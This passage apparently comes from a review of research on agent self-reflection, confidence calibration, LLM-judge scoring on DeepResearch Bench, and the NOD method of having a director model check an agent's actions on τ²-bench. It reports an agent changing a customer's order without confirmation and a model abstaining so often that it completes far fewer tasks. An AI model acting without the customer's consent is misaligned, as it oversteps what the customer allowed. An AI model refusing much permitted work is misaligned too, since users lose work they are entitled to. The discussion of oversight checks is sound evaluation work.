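One remedy they suggest, "confidence hysteresis", would make it harder for the agent to switch actions than to keep its original one. For example, the program could allow a switch only if confidence in the new action exceeds confidence in the old one by some margin. A small margin would stop few switches, because confidence rises after nearly every reflection. A large margin could make matters worse, since Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in tasks the agent went on to fail.

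The other suggestion, to verify that the new plan is better, would help only if the check used something other than the same confidence score. In the pen task, the program could check whether the observation lists a pen on the desk. This would keep the agent from abandoning a correct action even if its own reasoning had lowered its confidence in that action.

### Growing confident in a wrong plan

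Reflection can also leave a wrong plan in place and make the agent more confident in it. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which an agent starts with low confidence in a plan, finds a plausible but false justification for it, and then states high confidence. In their example, confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The average rise in confidence was 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the threshold and the length of the history. Because confidence rose in nearly every reflection, a rise is weak evidence that the action improved. Suppose reflection improves the action 40% of the time, and confidence rises whenever it does. If confidence rises in 95% of all reflections, it must also rise in 92% of those that don't improve the action. A rise would then increase the probability that the action had improved from 40% to only 42%.

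Confidence rises more in failed tasks than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the fact that successful tasks often start with confidence above 0.9, which leaves little room for an increase. But reflection starts only when confidence is below the threshold, so this explanation can apply only at their highest threshold, 0.95. The stopping rule may explain part of the difference, because a task that starts with lower confidence needs a larger rise to reach the threshold.

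The paper also says that confidence moves towards 0 or 1 after reflection, but its averages do not fit this description. At a threshold of 0.85 with full history, confidence after reflection averaged 0.835. If every score were 0 or 1, about 16% would have to be 0. But confidence rose in 95.7% of these reflections, so at most 4.3% of the scores could be 0.

Research on repeated self-correction suggests that a model can become more certain without continuing to improve. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model revise text over 10 rounds to make it less toxic, with a general instruction to improve in each round. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of the model's sampled responses varied. For multiple-choice questions about social bias, they measured it from the probabilities the model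 assigned to the options.

Uncertainty fell over successive rounds and then levelled off. Performance levelled off sooner, after about six rounds for toxicity and one for social bias, so uncertainty kept falling after the answers had mostly stopped improving. If the same happens to an agent, requiring revisions until its confidence is high could make it more certain without correcting a wrong action.

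In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, repeated correction also reduced calibration error. One likely reason is that their instructions specified the direction of change. When they inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's internal activations shifted towards toxicity immediately, even though earlier rounds had pushed them the other way. By contrast, a prompt that asks an agent for a better action does not indicate which action is better. Liu and colleagues also left out reasoning tasks, because researchers disagree about whether self-correction works on them, and did not measure stated confidence. Their results suggest a mechanism for the rises in agents' confidence but do not confirm it.

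### Scores for research reports

On DeepResearch Bench, a language model rates each report alongside a reference report. Du and colleagues calculate the final score from the two ratings:

score = 100 × report / (report + reference)

A score of 50 therefore means that the judge rated the two reports equally. The system whose planner Zhang and colleagues modified is called Enterprise Deep Research. The table shows its scores with and without reflection, next to those of two other research systems:

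| System | Overall | Insight | Comprehensiveness | Readability | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.45 | 43.73 | 46.46 | 47.22 | 49.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.71 | 49.45 | 49.51 | 50.00 | 50.12 |
| Enterprise Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.62 | 51.24 | 49.70 | 50.61 | 50.52 |
| With reflection, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.97 | 53.64 | 49.19 | 51.26 | 51.67 |
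| With reflection, GPT-5.1 | 52.09 | 54.21 | 51.60 | 50.13 | 50.69 |

The best evidence comes from comparing the two versions of Enterprise Deep Research that use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reflection raised the overall score by 1.35 points, which by the formula moved the reports from about 2.5% above the reference to about 8% above it. Insight improved most, while comprehensiveness fell slightly. The drop is surprising because the revised plan for Japan's elderly consumers, for example, had nine queries instead of four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's lead to both insight and comprehensiveness, but comprehensiveness was higher only in the GPT-5.1 version, and the table has no GPT-5.1 system without reflection for comparison.

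The researchers report relative gains with all four models they tested, averaging 6.4% and reaching 10.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 2.7%, so the average comes mainly from the other three models.

These scores have no error estimates, so differences of about a point should be interpreted cautiously. Gemini's own research system scored 48.88 in Du and colleagues' original experiments and 49.71 in Zhang and colleagues' table. This 0.83-point difference has nothing to do with reflection, yet it is more than half the size of the gain.

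The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also powered several of the systems and the one that produced the reference reports. *Caesar* (2026), which describes a web research agent, reports that a Gemini judge scored full answers from its own model family higher than other judges did, and that its bias was larger than that of the GPT or Claude judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a relatively strong preference of this kind in tasks that include images.

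Such a bias could distort comparisons between Gemini systems and others. It is less likely to explain the 1.35-point gain, because the system used Gemini both with and without reflection. The GPT-5.1 version also received the highest score, although GPT-5.1 is not a Gemini model.

To isolate the quality of the reasoning, Zhang and colleagues left out the benchmark's citation test, which checks whether sources support the claims in a report. This is a more serious gap because their method is meant to stop early factual errors from spreading, and the scores they used do not directly measure whether the reports contain fewer factual errors.

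### Having a separate model check the action

A program can also ask a separate model to check an action before executing it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, tested this on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Their method, NOD, divides the work among three roles:

- **The navigator** keeps a written record of what the customer wants, which constraints apply, what information is missing and what the agent has done.
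- **The operator** talks to the customer and proposes actions, using this record.
- **The director** checks critical actions, such as cancelling an order or booking a flight, and approves them, sends them back for revision or blocks them.

Whether the director checks an action depends on the action's type. The director skips searches and other actions that change nothing, but it checks a booking however confident the operator is.

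In one task, a customer asked to exchange a camera for the waterproof model with the highest resolution. The ordinary agent found the best model in stock and changed the order without presenting the choice or asking the customer to confirm it. Yang and colleagues classify the run as a policy violation. An agent could make this mistake while certain about which camera fits the request, and a confidence threshold would then allow the action.

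Ordinary self-reflection, in which the agent reviews its own work, lowered average success on the shop tasks from 40.7% to 38.4% across six models, with declines for five of them. On the airline tasks, it raised success for all six, from an average of 34.2% to 37.6%. The starting success rates are fairly close, so a difference in recovery or harm rates probably contributed to the opposite results.

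To separate the effects of the record and the director, Yang and colleagues tested several versions with four Qwen3 models. The table gives averages over these models. "Correct actions" is the share of executed critical actions that were correct:

| Version | Shop: tasks completed | Shop: correct actions | Airline: tasks completed | Airline: correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
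| Self-reflection | 38.9% | 78.4% | 39.3% | 84.2% |
| Written record, no director | 50.0% | 78.1% | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| Record, same model as director | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| Record, GPT-5.1 only updates it | 52.9% | 79.8% | 39.2% | 84.8% |
| Record, GPT-5.1 can request revision | 55.2% | 79.8% | 46.5% | 90.1% |
| Full NOD, GPT-5.1 can also block | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |

The written record alone raised success by almost nine points on the shop tasks and four on the airline tasks. Adding a director that used the same model as the agent did not clearly increase task completion further, although more of the airline actions were correct. Yang and colleagues compare the agent that had both the record and the director with the ordinary agent, and take the difference as evidence that tracking the task and checking actions both help. But the results with the record alone suggest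 that it produced nearly all of the gain in completed tasks.

Success rose to 55.2% on the shop tasks and 46.5% on the airline tasks when GPT-5.1, a stronger director, could request revisions. When GPT-5.1 only updated the record at the points where it would otherwise have requested a revision, airline success stayed at 39.2%. Telling the agent that its action was wrong therefore seems to help, at least when a more capable model objects. There are only 50 airline tasks, so the smaller differences in the airline results could be due to chance.

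Letting the director block actions made the executed actions more reliable but slightly reduced the number of completed tasks. The director also tended to block actions late. In 94% of the shop runs and 71% of the airline runs where it blocked an action, the agent had already executed an incorrect critical action.

Yang and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 for all three roles. Success rose from 60.8% to 69.3% on the shop tasks and from 52.0% to 54.0% on the airline tasks, where the gain amounts to one task. They did not test GPT-5.1 with the record but without the director, so these results don't establish that a strong model can check its own actions. Given the results for the smaller models, the record could account for much of the gain.

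When a method let GPT-5.1 simply abstain if it was uncertain, the share of its critical actions that were correct on the shop tasks rose from 86.6% to 96.5%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 60.8% to 25.4%. Stricter instructions for the director had a similar but milder effect on the shop tasks, where a larger share of executed actions was correct but fewer tasks succeeded.

New or repeated information from the customer can make as much difference as a checker. An ordinary agent based on Qwen3-14B completed 40.7% of the shop tasks when Qwen3-32B played the customer and 51.8% when GPT-5.1 did. Yang and colleagues explain that GPT-5.1 often repeated earlier constraints when the agent asked for confirmation. For example, when the customer wanted to return a lost item, the GPT-5.1 customer would ask again whether the return was possible without it, while the Qwen3-32B customer would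 only say yes.
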